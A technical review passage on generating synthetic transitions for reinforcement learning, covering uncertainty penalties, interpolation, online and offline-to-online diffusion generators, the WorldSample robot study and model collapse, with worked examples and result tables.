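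The result also depends on how u is defined. MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. Suppose two networks put the cart at 0.60 and 0.80, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. MOPO's measure is then 0.01, although at least one network must be badly wrong. Disagreement, measured as the largest distance from the average prediction, is 0.10. If both networks predict 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, because the push has a random strength, MOPO's measure is 0.10 and the disagreement is zero.

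*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the ideal u as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data rather than chance in the environment. Disagreement fits that description better than predicted variance does, but in the *MOPO* experiments predicted variance did about as well on D4RL and better on tasks that took the agent outside its data. Both did much better than no penalty. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) recommends the standard deviation of all the networks' predictions combined, which would be about 0.10 in both cart examples.

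*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) reproduced MOPO with ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and showed the tradeoff in λ. A policy trained without the penalty earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Larger penalties lowered the reward in the model and narrowed the gap between it and the reward in the simulator.

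### Disagreement about values

MOBILE penalizes disagreement between value estimates, because the same prediction error can be serious when the agent is about to fall and harmless elsewhere. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that MOBILE passes samples of the next state through the value function and subtracts a multiple β of the spread in the resulting values from the Bellman target. *VIPO* (2025), which builds on MOBILE, lists MOBILE as using seven dynamics networks.

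Suppose six of the seven networks predict that the risky action leads to C, worth 0, and one predicts B, worth 100. With γ = 0.9, six estimates are 0 and one is 90, so their average is 12.9 and their standard deviation is 31.5. At β = 0.2, the penalty lowers the target to 6.6, below the safe action's value of 10. But if every network gives B a probability of 15 percent, all seven expected values are 13.5 and the penalty is zero.

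The penalty also depends on the value function being accurate. Two unfamiliar next states can have equally inflated values, which leaves no disagreement to penalize. Sampling also makes the penalty noisy. With seven normally distributed estimates, the measured standard deviation is typically off by almost 30 percent, and *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that such noisy penalties disrupt training.

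*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds pessimism into the average over models instead of subtracting a penalty. For each state and action, its method, PhyB, takes the k models with the lowest expected next value q and weights each in proportion to exp(−q/κ). If five models give 6, 8, 9, 12 and 15, the estimate with k = 3 and κ = 2 is about 6.9, compared with a plain average of 10 and a worst case of 6. The estimate becomes less pessimistic as k rises and more pessimistic as more models are drawn. The proof that PhyB doesn't overestimate the real return assumes that the true dynamics are among the models, which is false when all the models are wrong in the same way.

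### Uncertainty in a diffusion generator

These penalties need several models whose predictions can differ, while SynthER and similar generators train only one. Sampling many next states from that generator for the same state and action is not a substitute, because the spread of the samples shows how random the generator has learned the outcome to be. Where it had no training data, the samples can cluster tightly around a wrong next state.

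The simplest remedy is to train several generators, which would take about two hours for seven copies of SynthER. Each generator outputs different states and actions, so the user can't compare their ordinary samples one by one. The user would have to fix s and a by inpainting and compare the next states. Separate one-step networks take less computation to query, but their disagreement is a direct sign of where those networks lack data and only an indirect sign of where the generator does.

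A Laplace approximation gets something like an ensemble from one trained network. It places a normal distribution over the parameters, centered on their trained values. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where it is flat. For example, if a parameter θ has a trained value of 2 and the loss near it is ½ × 25 × (θ − 2)², the variance is 1/25 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Drawing several sets of parameters from this distribution gives several versions of the network, whose outputs can disagree.

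Earlier work applied this approximation to the last layer of a denoiser. Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, object that the approximation requires a loss that corresponds to a log-probability, and the usual diffusion loss may not correspond to one. Their method, DUAL, extracts a policy from a trajectory diffusion model and applies the approximation to the policy's loss instead. A second measure uses a transition model, also extracted from the diffusion model, to detect shifts in state transitions.

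DUAL improved returns in several environments, but it uses uncertainty to decide what to explore once the agent can interact with the environment again. Its Laplace term describes uncertainty about the policy's action, so it may miss a generated transition that has a sensible action but a false outcome. Bui and colleagues did not test whether either uncertainty measure could reject bad synthetic transitions in a purely offline setting, so separate one-step networks remain the better-tested choice for that purpose.

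### Matching generated data to recorded data

DAMO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, penalizes transitions that are more common in model rollouts than in the recorded data. It trains a classifier to tell the two apart, which gives an estimate of

log [frequency of (s, a, s') in the rollouts / frequency in the recorded data]

DAMO compares how common a transition is in the model's rollouts with how common it is in the dataset, and subtracts α times the natural log of that ratio from the reward. A transition that is three times as common in the rollouts as in the dataset has its reward reduced by 1.1α, while one that is half as common has it raised by 0.69α. Because the comparison covers the whole transition, it discourages unfamiliar actions as well as outcomes inconsistent with the data.

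Because a close match to the recorded data doesn't keep the policy out of unfamiliar states, DAMO's objective has a second penalty, for differences between the transitions the policy meets in the model and those it would meet in the real environment. No offline dataset contains those real transitions, so Zhou and colleagues rewrote the objective so that the critic minimizes it and the policy maximizes it. Solving the critic's minimization has the same effect as adding the second penalty.

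On Hopper's medium-expert data, removing the first penalty led to overestimated values and a poor policy, while removing the second caused performance to decline late in training. DAMO averages 74.1 across twelve locomotion datasets, compared with 73.2 for MOBILE, but that lead depends on a score of 57.7 for MOBILE on Hopper's medium-replay data. Sims and colleagues list MOBILE's score on that dataset as 103.9.

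DAMO scored 0 on the random Walker2d data, where MOBILE scored 21.6. Staying close to a random policy leaves little room to improve, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that training also gets stuck in poor solutions. They prove that the exact objective never exceeds the real return, but this guarantee can fail if the classifier is inaccurate.

### Interpolating only between neighbors

A generator can also limit its own reach. Gao and colleagues create transitions by moving a recorded one part of the way towards another:

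new record = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁)

The formula applies to s, a, r and s' alike. If P is the transition function of the original data and P* that of the interpolated data, their error bound is

‖P(· | s, a) − P*(· | s, a)‖ ≤ ‖(s', r) − (s'*, r*)‖ + C(δ_s + δ_a)

The asterisks mark the new record, δ_s and δ_a are the distances the state and action moved, and C bounds how sharply outcomes change between nearby state-action pairs in the interpolated data. Every term shrinks as the two records get closer.

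Their method, BADA, therefore picks e₂ from the nearest states, either in the same trajectory or in the whole dataset. It measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. It then draws α between 0 and that distance, with a cap that starts at 0.2 and falls during training.

In the cart example, the record (0.50, 0.20, 1.00, 0.70) has a neighbor (0.60, 0.15, 1.00, 0.75). Their states are 0.10 apart, so α is at most 0.10, and the furthest new record is (0.51, 0.195, 1.00, 0.705). With C = 1, the bound is 0.02. Going halfway from the first record to a distant one, (−0.50, −0.20, 0.00, −0.70), gives (0, 0, 0.50, 0) and a bound of about 1.56. The movement is still right because the cart's dynamics are linear, but the reward of 0.50 may be wrong because the real reward may only ever be 0 or 1.

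At a wall or when a foot hits the ground, C may be enormous, and the bound then offers no protection.

Gao and colleagues tested BADA with ANQ, an offline algorithm that uses four value networks, on a tenth of the data from twelve locomotion datasets.

| Training data | Total score |
|---|---|
| 10 percent of the data | 529.6 |
| with random pairs interpolated (Mixup) | 383.4 |
| with neighbors in the same trajectory | 619.7 |
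| with neighbors in the whole dataset | 620.8 |
| all the data | 849.9 |

Mixup lost 106 of its 146 points on the medium-expert datasets, where it can blend an expert's transition with a mediocre one. BADA recovered 28 percent of the gap to the full dataset. When TD3+BC had all the medium data for HalfCheetah or Hopper, BADA changed its scores by less than a point.

### A fixed share of real data

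Many methods draw a fixed share of every batch from the real dataset. BADA uses one half. CEDGE draws 256 transitions from each source, so half of each batch also comes from its 5,000 target transitions, although they are only 9 percent of the combined data.

Real records correct a false outcome if they contain the same state and action. If a share f of the risky records is real, only 0.15 × (1 − f) of all risky records lead to B, so the agent chooses the safe action once f exceeds 26 percent. If the real data contain no risky transitions, only synthetic records update that action's value. With values stored in a table, the estimate would then stay at 13.5 even if 99 percent of the batch were real. Real data therefore can't correct errors in the regions they don't cover, where users most want new data.

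A high share also makes the learner reuse a small dataset many times. CEDGE draws each target transition about 25,600 times over its 500,000 training steps, which raises the risk of overfitting.

The best share of synthetic data depends on how much real data there is. With 10 percent of the real data or less, adding synthetic trajectories helped LaMA-DT at first, but using 1.5 times as many synthetic as real ones often either brought no further gain or lowered performance. With half of the real data or more, about one synthetic trajectory for every two real ones usually worked best. LaMA-DT also labels every trajectory as real or synthetic and sets the label to "real" when the policy acts. The policy can then learn from both kinds while distinguishing them, though the label doesn't correct a wrong transition.

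### The cost of stricter safeguards

All of these methods make synthetic data safer but lose some of what the generator could add. For example, LaMA-DT generates its most predictable trajectories at temperature 0, where its return was 896.8 instead of 937.8.

Strict filters can also throw away useful real data. In the CEDGE paper, filtering source transitions for HalfCheetah with halved gravity to keep only the better half lowered IQL's score from 44.2 to 14.9.

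Pessimism has a similar effect on value estimates. For unfamiliar state-action pairs on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, DAMO's average estimate was 95.2, while the real value was 819.6. The policy still scored 103.1, so underestimating these actions did little harm on a dataset that already contained expert behavior. On a mediocre dataset, where better performance depends on actions that rarely appear in the data, the same pessimism could limit how much the policy improves.

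Choosing how strict to make these safeguards is hard without access to the environment. Setting a filter's threshold on held-out real transitions controls how much good data the filter rejects near the recorded data, but doesn't show how many false transitions it accepts. RAVL needs no measure of dynamics error, but it also has settings to tune.

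## Generating data during learning, from simulated control to real robots

An offline learner cannot collect new data to correct its generator's errors, but an agent that can still act records the true outcomes of its actions. The value network learns from these records, and so does the generator the next time it trains. But the policy changes during learning, so a generator that matched earlier experience may produce few of the states and actions that occur under the current policy.

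### SynthER with a growing buffer

Lu and colleagues also built an online version of SynthER, which repeats a cycle every 10,000 environment steps:

1. The agent acts and stores its real transitions in one buffer.
2. The diffusion model trains on that buffer.
3. The model generates a million transitions, which go into a second buffer.
4. The agent trains on batches that are half real and half synthetic, with 20 updates per environment step.

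The underlying algorithm, SAC, normally makes one update per step. More updates could help it learn more from each real transition, but earlier work found that raising the rate to 20 lowered SAC's average performance. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and overestimated values. With batches of 256, 20 updates draw 5,120 transitions for every one the agent collects, so an agent training only on real data would use each transition 5,120 times on average. Taking half of every batch from the synthetic buffer halves that number.

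The usual remedy is to change the learning algorithm. REDQ, for example, trains ten value networks and computes each target from a random subset of them. On six simulated control tasks, SAC with SynthER matched or beat REDQ in most cases, with the largest leads on a four-legged walker and HalfCheetah. The runs lasted only 100,000 or 200,000 steps, so the comparison is about how fast the agents learn.

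The method reduces interaction with the environment but does not save computing time. A run of 200,000 steps took about 21 hours on one graphics processor, including 9 hours for training and sampling the diffusion model. REDQ took about 23 hours and ordinary SAC about 2. Where real steps are easy to collect, ordinary SAC could collect more of them instead.

Retraining only partly keeps the generator up to date. If it trains evenly on the whole real buffer, its samples reflect a mix of all policies so far. After 100,000 steps, only a tenth of the samples would resemble the latest 10,000 steps. Limiting the size of the synthetic buffer removes outdated samples but doesn't change this mix.

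### Generating the transitions worth learning from

Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritized Generative Replay*, steer an online generator towards transitions that should teach the agent the most. Their method, PGR, gives every real transition a relevance score and trains the diffusion model with that score as a condition. It then uses guidance to request scores drawn from the most relevant real transitions. Wang and colleagues compared three main definitions of relevance:

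- **Value:** Q(s, π(s)), the return the agent expects from the state.
- **Temporal-difference error:** r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a), the gap between the Bellman target and the current estimate.
- **Curiosity:** ½‖g(h(s), a) − h(s')‖², where h compresses a state into features and g predicts the next features. The score is high when g predicts the outcome badly.

The value and temporal-difference scores depend on the value network, which is unreliable early in training. The curiosity score uses a separate network instead. The table shows average returns on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum is 1,000. Each agent had 100,000 steps, or 300,000 for finger-turn.

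| Method | Quadruped-walk | Cheetah-run | Reacher-hard | Finger-turn-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDQ | 497 | 607 | 734 | 521 |
| REDQ with a curiosity bonus | 687 | 683 | 726 | 778 |
| SynthER | 727 | 729 | 839 | 554 |
| PGR, immediate reward | 510 | 661 | 715 | 541 |
| PGR, value | 738 | 779 | 894 | 805 |
| PGR, temporal-difference error | 802 | 704 | 918 | 839 |
| PGR, curiosity | 928 | 817 | 915 | 886 |

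Requesting transitions with a high immediate reward did worse than SynthER on every task. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent sees high-reward states in these samples but not how to reach them.

Curiosity did best or nearly best throughout. When Wang and colleagues replayed 10,000 generated transitions in the simulators of three robots, PGR and SynthER had very similar dynamics errors, so PGR's advantage came from which transitions it generated rather than their accuracy. Part of the advantage may come from curiosity itself, since REDQ gained 257 points on finger-turn when it received curiosity as an extra reward. PGR still did better than both REDQ and SynthER when they received that bonus.

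Curiosity can guide a generator toward outcomes that are random or incorrectly generated, as well as those that are new to the agent, because all three can be hard to predict. The similar dynamics errors suggest that incorrect generation was not a serious problem for these robots, but this could be different in a noisier environment.

Wang and colleagues also raised the share of synthetic data on quadruped-walk by keeping 128 real transitions in every batch and increasing the synthetic ones from 128 to 384 and then 896. With 384 synthetic transitions (75 percent of the batch), PGR still learned quickly, while SynthER improved less. With 896 (87.5 percent), both failed completely.

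SynthER had trained good policies offline on synthetic data alone, but its generator had learned from as many as two million transitions. An online generator in this test has at most 100,000. Wang and colleagues also used smaller diffusion models than the original, so a full-sized model could tolerate a higher share of synthetic data before failing.

### From a recorded dataset to a live environment

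An agent can also train offline first and then improve through a limited number of real steps. The offline dataset is still useful in the second phase, but its states and actions come from the old behavior policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the cost of this mismatch. Suppose the agent collects n new transitions and replays N old ones, and the current policy visits no state more than C times as often as the dataset does. In the main term of their error bound, the combined data then count as

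n + N/C

transitions from the current policy. With C = 100, a million old transitions are worth only 10,000 new ones. If the old data miss part of the region the policy visits, C is infinite and they add nothing to the guarantee.

Their method, EDIS, generates transitions that the current policy would be likely to meet. It uses the same three factors as the earlier analysis of generator errors. If p̂ is the diffusion model's distribution and d(s) is how often the current policy visits a state, EDIS multiplies the probability of each generated transition by

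[d(s) / p̂(s)] × [π(a | s) / p̂(a | s)] × [T(s' | s, a) / p̂(s' | s, a)]

The product corrects the states, actions and outcomes in turn. These ratios are unknown, so EDIS trains three networks to distinguish generated samples from real ones. The real states come from the most recent trajectories, the real actions from the current policy, and the real outcomes from recorded transitions. The gradients of the three networks then guide the denoising.

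Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 20 percent over the learners IQL and Cal-QL on locomotion, maze and robot-hand tasks. The correction for states is probably the weakest, because it has to learn from the few trajectories produced by recent policies. The correction for outcomes also lacks real examples where the current policy does something new.

*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Generation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler method, CFDG. It trains one diffusion model on both datasets, with each transition labeled as offline or online, and needs no extra networks. 80 percent of the generated samples carry the online label. With IQL, each training batch contains equal parts online, offline and synthetic data.

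| Learner | Locomotion, 12 datasets | With CFDG | AntMaze, 4 datasets | With CFDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 810 | 933 | 250 | 266 |
| PEX | 890 | 1024 | 264 | 284 |
| APL | 972 | 1081 | | |

These are total D4RL scores after online training. PEX adds a new policy to the one trained offline, and APL applies its pessimistic penalty only to offline data. The locomotion gains are between 11 and 15 percent but are uneven across datasets. Walker2d random alone accounts for 47 of the 134 points PEX gained.

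Huang and colleagues also tested the competing generators with IQL. On locomotion, CFDG did best of the three, followed by SynthER trained only on online data, then EDIS. On three robot-hand tasks, IQL averaged 25.7 alone, 26.6 with EDIS and 43.3 with CFDG. The gain from EDIS on the hand tasks is much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues reported across their tasks, but scores on the hand tasks vary so much between runs that the averages are rough.

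CFDG's samples are still far from the online data. Huang and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence from online transitions was 0.69 for offline transitions, 0.64 for EDIS's samples and 0.61 for CFDG's. By this measure, the offline and online data hardly overlap, and both generators' samples are only slightly closer to the online data.

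A generator that follows the current policy also can't show which untried actions are worth trying. Bui and colleagues criticize EDIS and CFDG for this reason. Policies trained with them represent the randomness of their actions but not the uncertainty due to limited data, so the agent may settle on a mediocre policy without exploring further.

### WorldSample: variations on what a robot has just done

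Real steps take the most effort to collect on physical robots, where a person often has to reset the scene after an attempt. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic transitions on a six-jointed arm with a gripper and two cameras. The arm had to press a toaster button, insert a block into a matching hole, pick a target from a plate of distractors, place an object in a container and move a ring from one peg to another.

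WorldSample builds on HIL-SERL, a system in which a robot starts from 20 human demonstrations and learns by trial and error while a person intervenes when necessary. WorldSample adds a video model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, which takes a starting image and a sequence of actions and predicts the images that follow. Xue and colleagues first use the demonstrations to adapt this model to the task, then keep training it on the robot's own attempts.

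To generate data, WorldSample takes a segment of a real attempt and changes its actions slightly:

new action = clip(ξ × a + ε)

The action a has seven entries, six for the hand's movement and one for the gripper. The factor ξ scales each entry by between 0.8 and 1.2 and stays the same for the whole segment. The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.05 and changes at every step, and clipping keeps the action within the robot's limits. The video model predicts what the cameras would have seen, and a separate reward model labels the predicted outcome a success or a failure. Every synthetic trajectory starts from a real image and stays close to actions that the robot really took. Generation runs in parallel with the robot, so the slow video model does not delay control.

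Two rules limit how the synthetic data affect the critic. The selection rule keeps a balance between generated successes and failures. Successes spread information about a rare reward, and failures lower the value of behavior that looks right but doesn't work. If Q₊, Q₋ and Q_real are the critic's average values for synthetic successes, synthetic failures and real data, the condition is

|(Q₊ + Q₋) − Q_real| ≤ δ

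The formula is odd as printed, because it compares a sum of two averages with a single average. If successes average 0.9, failures 0.1 and real data 0.5, the synthetic data look balanced, yet the left side is 0.5. The appendix describes the practice more loosely. Successes and failures go into separate queues, and the critic's values determine how many of each enter the training data.

The scheduling rule sets the share of synthetic data according to how uncertain the policy is. It measures uncertainty by the entropy H of the policy's actions on real states:

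share = 0.30 / (1 + κHᵖ)

With κ = 1 and p = 1, an entropy of 2 gives a share of 10 percent and an entropy of 0.5 gives 20 percent. Xue and colleagues use a linear approximation of this formula and cap the share at 30 percent. The cap is necessary because the formula gives more than 30 percent when the entropy is negative, which can happen with continuous actions.

They argue that the harm from synthetic errors disappears as the policy becomes certain. But this assumes that the harm is proportional to the policy's entropy, and a policy can be certain and wrong. The rule also gives synthetic data the most weight when the policy is certain.

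| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, WorldSample | Steps, HIL-SERL | Steps, WorldSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 84% | 95% | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| Insertion | 63% | 95% | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Sorting | 66% | 95% | 52,000 | 20,000 |
| Pick and place | 55% | 84% | 78,000 | 36,000 |
| Assembly | 10% | 42% | 96,000 | 40,000 |
| average | 56% | 82% | 56,000 | 23,000 |

WorldSample raised the success rate on every task, by 26 points on average, and cut training steps by 59 percent. It probably saved less robot time than that, because Xue and colleagues describe the 59 percent as a reduction in computation and the 23 percent drop in training time, from 83 to 64 minutes, as the reduction in physical interaction.

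Two other methods that use the same video model reached 64 and 69 percent. VLAW, in the version tested here, imitated 20 real demonstrations and 50 generated successes, while WMPO improved its policy only inside the video model. Neither learned by trial and error on the robot, which may explain their lower scores as much as how they used synthetic data.

Xue and colleagues tested the two rules on the insertion task.

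| Version | Success | Human intervention | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSample | 95% | 24% | 10,000 | 30 min |
| without scheduling | 61% | 43% | 18,000 | 48 min |
| without selection | 76% | 42% | 12,000 | 36 min |
| without either | 86% | 23% | 32,000 | 69 min |
| HIL-SERL, no synthetic data | 63% | 27% | 40,000 | 60 min |

The version with neither rule succeeded more often than the versions that lacked only one, although removing both should have done the most damage if each rule helped independently. It also trained for about two to three times as many steps, which could explain its higher score. Or each rule may do harm without the other, for instance if scheduling adds more synthetic data just when the mix of successes and failures is poor. The final scores can't distinguish these explanations because the runs differ in length.

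The evidence for the two rules together is clearer, since the robot reached 95 percent with them in less than a third of the steps. But Xue and colleagues don't report how many trials or training runs each percentage is based on. If each version had 50 trials, chance could explain the gap between 86 and 95 percent, but would be unlikely to explain the gap between 61 and 86 percent.

### Better images from the robot's own attempts

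Continued training on real attempts made a large difference to the video model. Xue and colleagues gave it the actions from real attempts it had not trained on and compared its predictions with the recorded video. They measured the match with PSNR, which rises as the squared pixel error falls; SSIM, which is 1 for identical images; and LPIPS, which measures perceived difference, so lower is better.

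| Training data for the video model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| general video only | 8.50 | 0.334 | 0.743 |
| with demonstrations | 10.27 | 0.428 | 0.809 |
| with robot attempts | 28.43 | 0.906 | 0.034 |
| with both | 29.66 | 0.910 | 0.035 |

Adding the robot's attempts to the demonstrations raised PSNR by 19.4 decibels, reducing the typical pixel error from about 31 percent of the brightness range to about 3 percent. The attempts alone produced nearly all of this improvement. Demonstrations cover a narrow range of mostly successful actions, while a learning robot's attempts also include failures and recoveries.

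The test favors models trained on attempts, because the test videos are attempts too. It also covers only actions that the robot executed, while WorldSample trains the policy on altered actions, for which no real video exists. If the model wrongly showed a block sliding into its hole after a small change to the action, the error would not affect these scores.

### When a generator learns from its own output

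All of these systems retrain their generators, which is dangerous if the generator's training set includes generated data, because each new model then copies the last one's errors and adds its own. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, although the survey *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that the term covers several distinct failures. According to one theory it describes, as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

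Rare events are likely to disappear first. In Walker2d's expert data, about one record in a million marks a termination. Even if a generator reproduced every frequency perfectly, and a million of its samples replaced the real data, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of them marked a termination. The next generator's training data would then contain no terminations, and no later generator could restore them.

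*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping the old data changes the outcome. It compares two options for each round, replacing the dataset or adding the new samples to all the earlier data. It analyzes the difference in a linear model, where each round fits a line to noisy data and then generates new data from it. The table shows how the error grows as a multiple of the first model's error.

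| Training data in round i | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| newest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 |
| new synthetic data only, i times as much | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| real data and all synthetic batches | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the total in round i, so its error has weight 1/i and its squared error has weight 1/i². The weights on the squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. If each new batch replaces the earlier data instead, every round adds a full new error.

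Experiments with larger models mostly gave the same result. Replacing the data made small language models worse at children's stories and a diffusion model worse at predicting the shapes of molecules, while accumulating data avoided the decline in both. With variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline. The error kept rising, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

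Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, trained GANs and diffusion models once on real images and then only on generated ones. The generated images drifted away from the real ones, and classifiers trained on them became worse at recognizing real images.

Keeping the original data doesn't always keep a model stable. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a diffusion model of human movement on the real recordings plus samples from its latest version. After 50 rounds, the generated movements didn't match their text instructions or follow the laws of physics. The model stayed stable when a physics simulator corrected each sample before training, even with as many synthetic movements as real ones. Unlike Gerstgrasser and colleagues,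 Gillman and colleagues discarded the older synthetic batches and continued training the same model instead of starting afresh, which may explain why the real data didn't prevent the decline.

None of these experiments used transitions. The human movement data come closest, because they also have to obey physics, but they include no rewards or value estimates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also draws its evidence mainly from text and images. It is still unknown how quickly a transition generator would collapse, and whether the learner's performance would drop before the samples looked wrong.

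A related result from reinforcement learning supports keeping real experience. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studies agents that learn several tasks in sequence and finds that a world model stays accurate on old tasks if its buffer never discards real data, while training without any replay completely overwrites what the model had learned. This forgetting happens because new tasks displace old ones, not because a model is training on its own output.

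SynthER avoids the loop because its diffusion model trains only on the real buffer, however many synthetic transitions the agent uses. PGR, CFDG and WorldSample also train their generators only on real data. Synthetic data still affect which real data the agent collects, because they shape its policy. If false synthetic transitions make a good region look worthless, the agent may stop going there. The real buffer, on which the next generator trains, will then lack the evidence that would correct the mistake.
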